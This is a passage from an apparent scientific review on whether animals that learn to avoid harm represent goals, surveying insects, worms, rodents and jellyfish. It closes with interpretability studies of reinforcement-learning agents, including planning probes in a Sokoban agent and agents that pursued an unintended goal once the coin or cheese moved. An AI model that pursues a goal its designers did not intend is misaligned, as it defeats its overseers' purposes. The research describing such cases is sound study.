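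A headless insect still has ganglia, clusters of nerve cells along its underside. In *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects*, a letter published the same year, Horridge pointed out that these ganglia already control much of each leg's posture, so lasting changes in posture might have to happen there too.

### The yoked partner

Shocks could make a leg rise without any learning, because strong stimulation often leaves an animal more responsive in general, an effect called sensitisation. To rule this out, Horridge wired a second insect in series with the first as a yoked partner, so it got the same shocks regardless of where its own leg was. If shocks just made legs twitchy or stiff, both insects should have changed equally. Only the first insect experienced a regular connection between a low foot and a shock, so a difference between the two suggests that the first learned from that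 connection.

After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge separated the pair and let each insect's own leg determine its shocks. The insects that had been in control received fewer shocks than their former partners, especially at the start. He got similar results when he trained one leg and tested another on a different body segment.

The yoked control has a flaw, however, which Russell Church described in 1964. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, explains that the two animals are not in symmetrical positions. When the first insect lifts its leg, the shocks stop for both, but when the partner lifts its leg, they continue. Suppose that half of all cockroaches are sensitive and keep a leg up after 10 shocks, while the other half need 50. None of them learns anything. There are four equally likely pairs:

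| Insect in control | Partner | Shocks to each | Leg of insect in control | Partner's leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 10 | Up | Up |
| Sensitive | Insensitive | 10 | Up | Down |
| Insensitive | Sensitive | 50 | Up | Up |
| Insensitive | Insensitive | 50 | Up | Up |

Every insect that controls the shocks ends with its leg raised, but only three-quarters of the partners do. A retest like Horridge's would not remove the problem, because more of the controlling insects would start it with a leg already raised.

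Willner also tested whether headless cockroaches remember what they seem to learn. He trained 120 of them for six minutes to lift a leg, then retested them after delays of up to three hours. Those retested within half an hour took fewer shocks than they had the first time. But the leg sank slowly after training, so insects retested early started with the leg higher, which made the task easier. Once he allowed for the starting position, the length of the delay no longer had a significant effect.

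Willner then trained other headless cockroaches to lower a leg, a task where a slowly sinking leg could not be mistaken for memory. They managed this too, even with brief shocks that usually made the leg rise by reflex. This partly answers Church, because the insects seemed to adopt whichever position was safe. But Willner thought a simpler reaction to shock might still explain the result. For example, a leg that moved whenever a shock came and otherwise stayed still would spend most of its time in the safe position, wherever that was. When he retrained insects on the lowering task after 15 minutes, they did no better than the first time.

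Willner did find one sign of a brief memory. Insects that had to switch immediately from lowering to lifting took an average of 128 shocks, compared with 68 for those that had 15 minutes in between. But this could be because a leg that had just been low was harder to raise. Willner thought it safest to keep an open mind about whether the headless cockroach learns at all. Horridge's result with a second leg is harder to explain by leg position, unless the shocks had raised that leg too. Willner could not check that result because he had removed all the other legs. The cockroach is the most famous case of avoidance without a brain, but there are more convincing ones.

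### Spinal cords without a brain

The evidence from rats is better. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers cut rats' spinal cords in the upper back, so the brain could no longer communicate with the hind legs. A rat then received a shock to a leg muscle whenever that leg was extended. It held the leg bent for longer and longer, while its yoked partner, which received shocks at the same times regardless of its own leg position, did not.

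The researchers later let the trained and yoked rats control their own shocks, along with rats that had never been shocked. The trained rats learned faster than the previously unshocked rats, and the yoked rats failed to learn. Sensitisation can't easily explain this, because the yoked rats had received the same shocks as the trained rats and did worse than rats that had received none. Church's objection doesn't explain it well either, since the trained rats also did better than a group that was not yoked to them.

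The third group was important because uncontrollable shocks can impair the yoked animal's ability to learn. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* reports that six minutes of these shocks, about 180 in all, can prevent this learning for up to 48 hours. An experimenter who compared only trained and yoked animals might therefore mistake the yoked animal's impairment for learning by the trained animal.

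Grau and colleagues found at least part of the trace outside the spinal cord. When they cut the nerve from the cord to the leg after 30 minutes of training, the rat still held the leg up. The leg also stayed up when they removed the part of the cord that the learning had required. But it dropped when they gave a drug that blocks the chemical signal from nerve to muscle. Training had apparently increased the number of receptors for that signal where the nerve meets the muscle, so the muscle responded more strongly.

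A more responsive muscle does not represent what bending the leg achieves. But this trace explains only how the rat keeps holding its leg up, and cutting the nerve before training prevented learning. The start of the shock mattered rather than its end, so relief does not seem to have reinforced the response, contrary to what Mowrer would have expected.

In mice, some of the trace seems to be in the spinal cord. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes experiments that Aya Takeoka and her colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They isolated the spinal cords of mice from the brain, let the hind legs hang freely, and shocked a leg when it drooped too far. Within ten minutes, these mice held their legs high enough to avoid the shocks, while yoked mice, which received the same shocks regardless of leg position, did not.

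The next day, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the trained mice now got shocks whenever their old partners' legs drooped. The trained mice still kept their legs up, although this no longer prevented shocks. If they had been tracking what lifting achieved, they should have begun to let their legs drop, but ten minutes may be too short for that. When the researchers instead repeated the original training, the mice reached the safe position faster than on the first day.

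Learning and recall depended on different cells. Tests on six strains of mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled, showed that learning failed without certain neurons near the back of the cord, identified by the gene *Ptf1a*. *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall* (Bichara, 2024) reports that these neurons became more active during learning and adjusted how strongly the cord passed on signals from pain fibres. Silencing them on the second day did not affect recall, but silencing another group, closer to the belly side and identified by the gene *En1*, made the cord behave as if it had never learned. Exciting the *En1* neurons made the legs reach the safe position 80% faster.

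Willner's objection about leg position could also apply here, since a leg that still hung higher the next day wouldn't have to move as far. But the overnight effect depended on particular neurons in the spinal cord, so a stiff leg or a stronger muscle can't fully explain it.

Some researchers deny that this is true associative learning, because the shock already makes the leg bend and training only strengthens that tendency. Grau and colleagues reply that learning in whole animals usually builds on existing tendencies too, as when a rat learns to press a bar for food. The objection matters for how much a spinal cord can learn, but less for the question here, because learned avoidance requires only that a response come from experience of harm and reduce later harm, and the mouse's response did both.

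### Jellyfish that stop bumping into things

Box jellyfish have no central brain but, unlike the spinal mice, they are intact, healthy animals. *Tripedalia cystophora*, about a centimetre across, hunts among mangrove roots that can tear its body. It has four small structures called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), the animal judges its distance from a root by how dark the root looks against the water. This contrast changes from day to day with rain, algae and waves, so a fixed rule would often mislead the animal.

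Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues tested whether the jellyfish could adjust. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* describes the three kinds of tank they used, each for seven and a half minutes. In a tank with black and white stripes, which looked like nearby roots, the jellyfish never hit the wall. In a plain grey tank, they bumped into it throughout. In a tank with grey and white stripes, which looked like distant roots, they began to stay clear of the wall after bumping into it three to five times. According to Oceanbites' *Thinking out of the box*, their average distance from the wall rose by half and they made four times as many quick turns away from it.

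In a Science Friday interview, *Are Jellyfish Smarter Than We Think?* (2023), Garm argued that the other two tanks show neither stripes nor bumps are enough alone. The grey tank doesn't quite show this for bumps, because bumping might make a jellyfish turn away more readily from anything it sees, and in a plain grey tank there was nothing to turn away from.

Researchers cut a rhopalium, a sensory organ with eyes, from a box jellyfish and showed it a grey stripe that moved towards it. At first it did not respond. After they had paired the stripe with a weak electric shock for a few minutes, it produced the rapid signals that normally make the jellyfish turn. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that the organ did not become more responsive when the stripe and the shock came separately.

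This result also makes it less likely that the jellyfish learns what turning achieves, because the isolated organ learned even though its signals could not move it away from the stripe. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary on the experiments, presents them as operant conditioning, which it defines as learning to do something for a desired outcome. In the organ, however, pairing a stripe with a shock was enough to give an existing response a new trigger, much as in Grey Walter's robot. In the living jellyfish, the trace might be no more than a lower contrast threshold for turning.

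No one knows how long the trace lasts. Garm guesses half an hour to an hour, since an older memory would be misleading once the water had changed. The neuroscientist Catharine Rankin wanted to know whether the jellyfish would stop avoiding the stripes after seeing them many times without a bump. This is Hull's problem again. A jellyfish that forgot within the hour could relearn the avoidance after a few more bumps.

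### One trace from start to finish in the fruit fly

Researchers know more about where learning happens in the headless cockroach and the jellyfish than about what changes when they learn. In the fruit fly, they can follow a trace most of the way from the harm to the response. *Suppression of a single pair of mushroom body output neurons in Drosophila* (Ueoka, Hiroi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual training. Flies smell one odour while they receive shocks, then a second odour without shocks. When they later choose between the two, they tend to avoid the first.

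The change takes place in the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain, and happens roughly like this:

1. The odour activates receptor cells, which pass the signal on to the mushroom body. As *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability* explains, only a small subset of its main cells, the Kenyon cells, responds to any one odour.
2. The shock activates a group of neurons that release dopamine in particular parts of the mushroom body.
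3. Where a Kenyon cell is active as dopamine arrives, its connections to nearby output neurons weaken. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* notes that these output neurons are ones that favour approach.
4. When the odour returns, it drives the approach neurons less than before. *The Making of Long-Lasting Memories* adds that, in a simplified model, it still drives the neurons that favour avoidance as strongly as ever, so the fly avoids the odour.

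The last step assumes that the two kinds of output were about equal before training, as *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* proposes. Suppose an odour gives approach and avoidance a strength of 10 each, which cancel. If training reduces approach to 6, avoidance is stronger by 4. An odour that activates different Kenyon cells still gives 10 for each. One that activates half of the same cells might give 8 for approach and 10 for avoidance, so the fly would generalise by avoiding it slightly, without having to judge that the two odours are similar.

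Experiments support this balance. *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior* reports that blocking certain output channels radically changed how untrained flies responded to odours. Earlier experiments that blocked all the outputs had found no apparent effect, as expected if the channels normally cancel out. Changing the balance can apparently steer a fly that has learned nothing about the odour.

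The trace records which odour the fly smelled, because only that odour's connections have weakened. It also records that something bad came with the odour, but not what the bad thing was. *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* describes experiments in which researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons while a fly smelled an odour. The fly formed an aversive memory even though it had received no shock. The trace resembles the critic's stored value in the actor-critic model, which also doesn't record what the bad thing was.

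The trace also doesn't record what happens when the fly leaves. During training the shocks come whatever the fly does, so it can't learn anything about leaving. If the shock later became harmless somewhere else, without the odour, the weakened connections should stay weak and the fly should keep avoiding the odour. A fly that stopped avoiding it at once would need another mechanism too. Flies may have other mechanisms, since they can steer by a stored heading, but this trace is enough to explain why a fly avoids an odour that came with shock.

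### Worms that avoid bacteria, and perhaps their descendants

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons and also learns from harm. It eats bacteria in rotting fruit, but some, such as the *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* strain PA14, can kill it. *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* explains that worms are attracted to PA14 at first because they can't tell it from related bacteria that may be nutritious.

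Researchers measure the worms' preference by placing them between PA14 and their ordinary laboratory food, a strain of *E. coli* called OP50:

choice index = (worms choosing OP50 − worms choosing PA14) / all worms that chose

In Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues' *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2025), untrained worms scored about −0.4, meaning about 70 in every 100 went to PA14. Worms that had spent 24 hours on PA14 had a clearly positive score.

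Researchers agree that the exposed worms learn to avoid the bacteria, but they dispute whether the worms' descendants inherit the avoidance. Coleen Murphy's laboratory at Princeton reported that it lasts for four further generations. In *A natural bacterial pathogen of C. elegans uses a small RNA*, Sengupta, St. Ange and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, attribute it to a small RNA molecule that the worms take in from the bacteria. A clean test of inheritance has to start with the grandoffspring, the first generation never exposed to the bacteria, because the offspring were embryos inside their mothers during the exposure.

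In *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025) tried to repeat the result at Harvard. Avoidance was strong in the trained worms and modest in their offspring, but the researchers could not detect it reliably in the grandoffspring, even when they varied the temperature and lighting and used bacteria from Murphy's laboratory. A fluorescent marker of the worms' response to PA14 showed much the same pattern.

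Akinosho and colleagues, independently of both laboratories, did find avoidance in the grandoffspring. They pooled four trials, with 43 test plates for that generation. In *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, a commentary on their paper, MacNeil (2025) judges that the evidence for inheritance is growing. That evidence now includes an independent result for two generations, though not for four.

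The laboratories might disagree partly because of OP50, the alternative food in the choice test. Gainey and colleagues note that OP50 is mildly harmful, so untrained worms that go to PA14 may be avoiding the food they grew up on. In four experiments, changing only the plates on which the worms ate OP50 shifted the choice index by more than 0.4. An effect that large could hide or exaggerate a small inherited difference. The length of exposure can matter too. *Inheritance of Stress Responses via Small Non-Coding RNAs in Invertebrates and Mammals* describes offspring that were more attracted to PA14 if their mothers had been exposed for four hours, but averse to it if their mothers had been exposed for eight.

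Both sides agree that the avoidance can pass to the first generation of offspring. Gainey and colleagues confirmed that this requires two proteins that transport RNA, so the offspring seem to inherit something molecular. If grandoffspring inherit it as well, a trace of their grandmothers' experience makes them avoid a harm they never experienced themselves. It would be strange to say that such a worm had learned that leaving keeps it safe. But the argument about goals doesn't depend on this dispute, because the avoidance in the fly is well established and researchers understand its mechanism better.

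### What the simple cases refute

The claim that all learned avoidance requires a represented goal now looks false. A fly learns from shock to avoid an odour, and weakened connections that encode nothing about the result of leaving can explain its response. The mice show that avoidance can be learned and kept overnight without a brain. Saving the claim would require finding another state in the fly that represents being safe, and showing that the fly no longer avoids the odour without it.

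Someone who thinks learned avoidance needs a represented goal could reply that no one gave these animals a revaluation test, so no one has shown that they lack goals. This objection is fair for the jellyfish, whose circuits researchers have not yet mapped, and to some extent for the spinal mice. It is weaker for the fly, because the argument against a goal there rests on a known mechanism rather than on a failure to respond to a change in value.

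Another reply is that even these animals represent something. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* treats the box jellyfish's obstacle avoidance as minimal representation. The jellyfish turns away from the obstacle's side, so its signals must carry some information about direction. By the looser standards of Dretske and Millikan, the fly's trace also represents danger. But these are representations of an obstacle or a harm, not of an outcome the animal acts to bring about.

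None of this shows that a rat crosses its box in the same way. The male rats crossed less once their safety signal had come to predict shock, so they were using information that a trace like the fly's doesn't contain. A rat also has to respond to a tone several seconds before any shock is due, whereas a spinal mouse gets a shock the moment its leg droops. Grau and colleagues note that the brain can connect events across gaps in time much more freely than the spinal cord can.

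Even finding a trace in a rat's spinal cord would not show how the rat learned. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes experiments in which animals with intact brains earned food by making a spinal reflex stronger. After long training, the reflex stayed stronger even when the experimenters cut the cord. The cord had stored the change, but the brain had connected the reflex with food.

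## Whether goals can be found in the brains of animals that avoid

Revaluation tests can show that a rat used information about an outcome, but not where its brain held that information when it chose. Recordings might, if we know what to look for. Many neurons change their firing before an animal avoids something, and the change may reflect fear, attention or the coming movement. To count as a goal signal, the activity should meet three demands:

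1. It stands for a state that the animal is not yet in, such as being inside a shelter across the arena.
2. The brain compares it with the animal's current state, and the difference affects what the animal does.
3. Disrupting it spoils the choice of action, and shifting it makes the animal act to reach a different state.

Recordings can support the first two demands, but they only show correlations. The third requires an intervention, and shifting the signal is a better test than disrupting it. A broken satnav or a flat tyre can stop a driver from arriving, but only a new address in the satnav will send the driver to a particular other place. When Sears and colleagues quietened part of the striatum, male rats crossed less, but this doesn't show what the neurons there represented. The signal that Macdonald and colleagues silenced came after each successful crossing, too late to have guided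 it.

*A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* points out that an animal may reach a goal through a chain of reflexes while it can sense cues that lead there, but has to store the location of a shelter it can no longer sense. The most useful experiments therefore remove the cues that could guide the animal directly.

### Rats that turn back before a shock

The hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering places, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a certain spot. When the animal pauses, these cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that matches a path through its surroundings. Researchers call this replay and can work out the path from the order of firing.

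*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* describes a 2017 experiment in which Wu and colleagues recorded replay in rats during avoidance. The rats first explored a straight track that was half dark and half bright. The next day they explored it again, then started from the bright half and got two mild shocks when they entered a zone at the dark end. When next allowed to explore freely, they tended to stay in the bright half. At the boundary between the halves, their place cells fired in sequences that ran from where they stood to the shock zone. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* reports that these sequences occurred just before the rats turned around.

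The activity meets the first demand, since it stands for a place that the rat has not reached. It also represents where walking on would lead, which the fly's odour-shock trace does not. But the rat avoids that place, so the replay represents the harm and not a goal. Knowing where the next steps lead may be enough for a rat that only has to hold back, provided that something else in the brain marks the place as bad. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* suggests that the replay may reactivate a record of the shock's unpleasantness in the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

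Replay might also have a simpler role. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* simulates an agent that runs 30 laps of a track and then receives one shock. Replay enters the shock zone partly because the agent has spent a lot of time there, just as the rats had strongly preferred the dark half before the shocks. These replays help the simulated agent learn to avoid the shock zone. Suppose a shock is worth −1 and harm counts for 10% less with each step of distance. Replaying the path could give the three places before the shock zone, starting with the nearest, stored values of −0.9, −0.81 and −0.73. These values could later make the rat turn back without looking ahead.

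Interrupting the replay during some of the pauses could help distinguish these explanations. If the rat uses replay to look ahead, it should be more likely to walk on after the interrupted pause. If replay only trains stored values, the effect should appear on later approaches. The evidence from Wu and colleagues is correlational, so we can't tell from it which would happen.

Other recordings show when an animal remembers a shock, but not what it expects. In *Control of recollection by slow gamma dominating mid-frequency gamma in hippocampus CA1*, mice sat still while the floor carried them towards a shock zone, then moved away. Just before they moved, a slower rhythm of hippocampal activity was stronger than a faster one. This is a useful marker of recollection, but it doesn't identify a place.

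*Hippocampal place cell remapping occurs with memory storage of aversive experiences* reports an experiment with 14 rats that had learned to take a short path to food. A mild shock then taught them to avoid the path. Some received the shock under scopolamine, a drug that impaired this learning but left the place cells' tuning and their response to shock intact. The locations where the cells fired changed more after shocks the rats remembered than after shocks they forgot, which shows that the change accompanies memory storage. But the cells' preferred locations did not move towards or away from the shocked place, so the change looks more like part of a trace than a signal of where to go.

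### Mice that flee to a missing shelter

Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, tested where mice run when something frightens them. They put mice in a round arena with 20 holes, only one of which led to a shelter. After seven minutes, the researchers showed the mice a dark spot expanding overhead, which mice fear without training. The mice began to react after about 0.2 seconds and ran almost straight to the shelter, even when the spot was between them and the shelter. They turned their heads towards the shelter before running, and on 91.5% of trials they turned the shorter way.

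A loud sound also made mice in the open flee every time, but mice already in a shelter fled on only 6% of trials, even though the sound was about equally loud there. Fleeing is therefore not a fixed reaction to the sound.

The shelter's smell or appearance could still have drawn the mice to it. To test this, Vale and colleagues waited until a mouse was in the middle and then rotated the outer ring of the arena, including the shelter and the nearby landmarks, by 36 to 90 degrees. All eight mice ran to where the shelter had been and stayed there for an average of 4.6 seconds. In another experiment, the researchers removed a shelter from the centre of the arena. Mice normally dislike open centres, but they ran there and stopped, some for up to 15 seconds. They can't have stopped because they saw or felt the shelter, so they must have stored its location.

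The memory formed and changed quickly. One visit of as little as 18 seconds was enough for an accurate escape. When the shelter moved to the opposite side, four of nine mice fled to the new place on the first trial after they had found it. The other five first ran to the old place, and four of them then ran straight to the new one.

The most informative result came from closing the shelter. Mice explored for seven minutes with no threat present and found the hole shut. When a slowly expanding spot then appeared, they froze on 95% of trials and fled on 5%. They fled to the shelter again once it had been open for five minutes. This is close to a revaluation test, because the mice learned that the shelter was useless without first fleeing there in vain, which would have left a link from the spot to running intact.

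A fairly simple mechanism could produce most of this. Many animals keep a running total of their own movements, which gives them the direction and distance home. A threat could make the mouse run until that distance reaches zero, and the absence of a usable home could make it freeze instead. This mechanism stores a place where the mouse is not and compares it with the mouse's current position, so it would meet the first two demands without a detailed map or any reasoning.

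Later work shows how limited the planning can be. In 2021, Philip Shamash and colleagues put an obstacle between mice and their shelter. The mice soon learned to run to the obstacle's edge first, and kept doing so after it was removed. A mouse that worked out the best route afresh would have run straight to the shelter. These mice had stored the edge as a subgoal on the way to the shelter. Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022), in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, gave mice several routes to a shelter. After about ten minutes of exploring, the mice preferred routes that were shorter and pointed more directly at the shelter, even at the first threat. They had no earlier escapes to learn from, so Claudi and colleagues credit an inborn rule of thumb that uses what mice learn by exploring.

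In a 2023 study, Campagner, Branco and others recorded from the brain, which Vale and colleagues had not done. They found that neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and the superior colliculus signal the shelter's direction relative to the mouse. When they blocked the pathway between these regions, mice sometimes fled away from the shelter, though they could still start to flee and turn normally. This satisfies the disruption half of the third demand. Shifting the signal so that mice run to a place the experimenter chose would be stronger evidence.

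These mice learned only where to run. The spot and the sound had never hurt them, so this was not learned avoidance in the strict sense. The experiments show that a mouse's defences can use a stored goal, but a rat that learns to cross a box after being shocked might still do so without one.

### The fly's preferred heading

Insects provide the best evidence that a brain compares a goal with the animal's current state. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* explains that an insect could keep a course by encoding its current and desired directions in the same frame of reference and comparing them. A brain region called the central complex contains an internal compass, in which a bump of activity moves as the insect turns. In fruit flies, other neurons in this region appear to encode the direction in which the fly wants to go.

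Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, studied three groups of cells that connect the compass to the fly's movements. Each group receives a copy of the current heading, shifted by about 120 degrees from the others. To see why shifted copies help, suppose that two copies are shifted 60 degrees to the left and right of the true heading, and the third by 180 degrees. Suppose also that each group's output is the cosine of the angle between its copy and the goal:

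| Fly's heading relative to the goal | Left-shifted group | Right-shifted group | Third group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | No turn |
| 30° to the right | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | Turns left |
| 30° to the left | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | Turns right |
| Directly opposite | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Either way, and fast |

The first two groups set the direction of the fly's turn. When the fly faces directly away from its goal, their outputs balance, and the third group helps by making any turn stronger. The real cells' responses don't follow cosines exactly, but the principle is the same.

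Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found cells whose activity matched the fly's goal direction, then activated small groups of them with light. The flies turned to walk in directions that the experimenters had chosen. This meets the third demand. In the example, a fly facing 30 degrees to the right of its goal would turn left, but if the goal were moved 60 degrees to the right, the fly would turn right.

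But these flies had settled on a heading, as flies often do when they cross unfamiliar ground, and were not avoiding anything. In *A neural circuit architecture for rapid learning in goal-directed navigation*, Dan, Hulse and colleagues (2024) heated flies when they faced in some directions, and the flies came to prefer others. They propose that a heated fly uses its compass to form a goal heading, and they found that flies need their compass neurons in order to change their preferences. However, this experiment interfered with the fly's sense of its current heading, not with the stored goal, and a fly without a compass could fail whether or not it learns by storing a goal.

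*Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain* combines learning from harm with recordings of a goal signal. Tethered butterflies flew at a steady angle to an artificial sun. The researchers gave them weak shocks whenever they flew within 90 degrees of their chosen direction, which made them adopt a new one. Some neurons changed their preferred direction along with the butterfly's. These neurons did not change when the researchers disturbed the compass instead, so they seem to encode the goal rather than the current heading. Shock can therefore shift a goal signal in one insect, and artificially shifting a similar signal can steer another. None of these experiments did both in the same animal, though it would be surprising if the two insects used entirely different mechanisms.

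It is less certain whether this is a goal representation in the sense used for the rat. A preferred heading works like a thermostat's setting, so it meets McFarland's standard, but it may contain no record that one direction was hot and another was cool. A stored value could have set the heading during training and then played no further part in steering. One way to find out would be to chill the fly after training, so that warmth became welcome. A fly that knew where the heat had been should steer that way at once, even with the heat off, while a fly that had stored only a heading should keep to it.

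### Larvae that flee only from a bad place

Fruit-fly larvae have far simpler brains than adult flies, but they also seem to compare a remembered state with their current one. In Gerber and Hendel (2006), *Outcome expectations drive learned behaviour in larval Drosophila*, larvae smelled one odour on jelly with an added taste and another on plain jelly, then chose between the odours. Larvae trained with bitter quinine avoided the odour paired with it if the test dish also contained quinine, but not if the dish was plain. Strong salt had the same effect. Larvae trained with sugar approached the odour paired with it on a plain dish but not on a sweet one.

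Gerber and Hendel concluded that a larva acts on its memory only when it expects to gain by doing so. On a plain dish, there is no quinine to escape. *Maggot learning and Synapsin function* compares this to people who use an emergency exit only in an emergency. For sugar, the rule is:

expected gain = value that the odour predicts − value of the present taste

Schleyer (2012), in *Integrating past, present and future*, reports a test of this rule with different concentrations of fructose:

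| Sugar in training | Sugar at test | Learned approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 M | None | Yes |
| 0.2 M | 0.02 M | Yes |
| 0.2 M | 0.2 M | No |
| 0.2 M | 2 M | No |
| 2 M | 0.2 M | Yes |

Context is the simpler explanation for the quinine result, but it doesn't fit the sugar results. Animals often remember better in surroundings like those in which they learned, and a bitter test dish resembles the bitter training dish. By the same reasoning, larvae should act on their sugar memory most readily on a sweet dish, but they did the opposite. This can't be simply because sugar stops larvae from searching, since a 0.2 M sugar dish abolished the approach in larvae trained with 0.2 M but not in those trained with 2 M.

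The case is weaker for avoidance. Gerber and Hendel trained larvae with quinine on one odour and salt on the other, then tested them on quinine. Larvae avoided the quinine odour if the salt had been weak or medium, but not if it had been strong. If tasting quinine during the test brought back only the memory of quinine, all three groups should have avoided that odour. But any nasty taste might bring back memories of other nasty tastes, in which case the memory of strong salt could have cancelled the memory of quinine.

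A single calculation of gain also does not fit all the results. Going from quinine to sugar is a bigger improvement than going from plain jelly to sugar, yet larvae approached the sugar odour no more strongly on a bitter dish than on a plain one. Schleyer therefore proposes separate systems for seeking reward and escaping punishment. In his account, learned escape switches on when the present taste is at least as bad as the odour predicts. This rule is odd for an animal that calculates its gain, because on a very bitter dish such an animal should approach an odour that predicts only slight bitterness. A switch that turns on escape in bad surroundings would explain the behaviour while requiring less foresight from the larva.

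The comparison could be simple. A larva could subtract the value of the present taste from the stored value of an odour without knowing what its movements achieve. However, *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila* reports that larvae also remember what kind of good or bad taste came with an odour. That makes the memory a better candidate for representing an outcome than a stored value alone, but no one has located the comparison in the larva's brain. Schleyer can say only that it must happen after the odour has activated the memory.

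The behaviour isn't universal either. Adult flies avoid an odour that came with shock even when there is no shock at the test. Honjo and Furukubo-Tokunaga reported in 2009 that larvae, too, can avoid an odour that came with quinine when there is no quinine at the test. Schleyer replies that the two researchers had bathed the larvae in quinine for 30 minutes, so the bitter taste may have lingered despite washing.

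Varying the quinine as Schleyer varied the sugar would help separate context from expectation. Larvae would learn with a medium concentration, then choose between the odours on weaker or stronger quinine. If context explains the result, avoidance should weaken as the concentration moves away from the training level in either direction. Under Schleyer's rule, avoidance should disappear on the weaker quinine but persist on the stronger.

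## Whether trained artificial agents represent goals

Researchers can read every connection and internal state of an artificial neural network, whereas nobody has a complete wiring diagram for a rat. They also know the rule that trained the network, and they can copy it, change one part and run it again in the same situation. They can therefore examine in unusual detail how an agent learns to avoid certain squares of a simulated maze when it loses points for entering them. It is doubtful that losing points harms the agent, just as it is doubtful that a knock harmed Grey Walter's robot, but we can still ask whether the agent represents what its avoidance achieves.

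### How an agent learned and how it chooses

A simple model-free learner's look-up table can't hold a plan. Modern agents usually replace the table with a neural network. The training rule can still be model-free, but it doesn't determine how the network computes its choices. If predicting consequences earns more reward, training might produce a network that predicts them.

Model-free training can therefore produce an agent that uses a model. Likewise, even if dopamine trains a rat's brain by signalling surprise, as in the actor-critic, that signal could have trained circuits that look ahead, so the rat need not choose by stored values alone.

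### A puzzle solver that plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no explicit model of the puzzle and is of a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Such agents play better when they get extra time to compute, which suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement.

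Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They therefore looked for two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The board doesn't show either one, because both depend on what the agent does later.

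They searched with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. Each probe was given only the activity for one square and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

The decoded directions formed paths from boxes to targets. These paths seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the agent began with a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more closely. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is the weakest, because it comes mainly from individual examples.

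Like a recording from a brain, a probe shows only a correlation, since the network may never use the information that the probe finds. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would change. They made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. Left alone, it chose the short one. The researchers then added to its internal activity the pattern that their probes associated with never using the squares on the short route, along with the pattern for starting on the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The agent solved the level by the long route this often:

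| Layer of the network changed | Agent's route, probe's pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe's pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance that keeps the agent from taking the short route leaves only the long one. But the differences are large, which is good evidence that the agent uses the plan. The plan also became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time.

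The evidence that the agent represents a goal is less complete. The researchers changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. We can learn a lot from the experiment about the agent's knowledge of what its moves lead to, but much less about what it wants. To test what it wants, the researchers could try to make some targets worthless to the agent and see whether its plans stopped leading there.

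### When the penalised square moves

An agent can do perfectly in training and still have learned something its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to collect a coin at the far end of a video-game level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Agents trained in mazes with cheese near the top right corner also tended to head for that corner after the cheese had moved. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues reported that 11 channels in one maze-running network tracked the cheese, and that changing these channels could partly redirect the agent. Their intervention comes closer to shifting a goal than the Sokoban experiment does.

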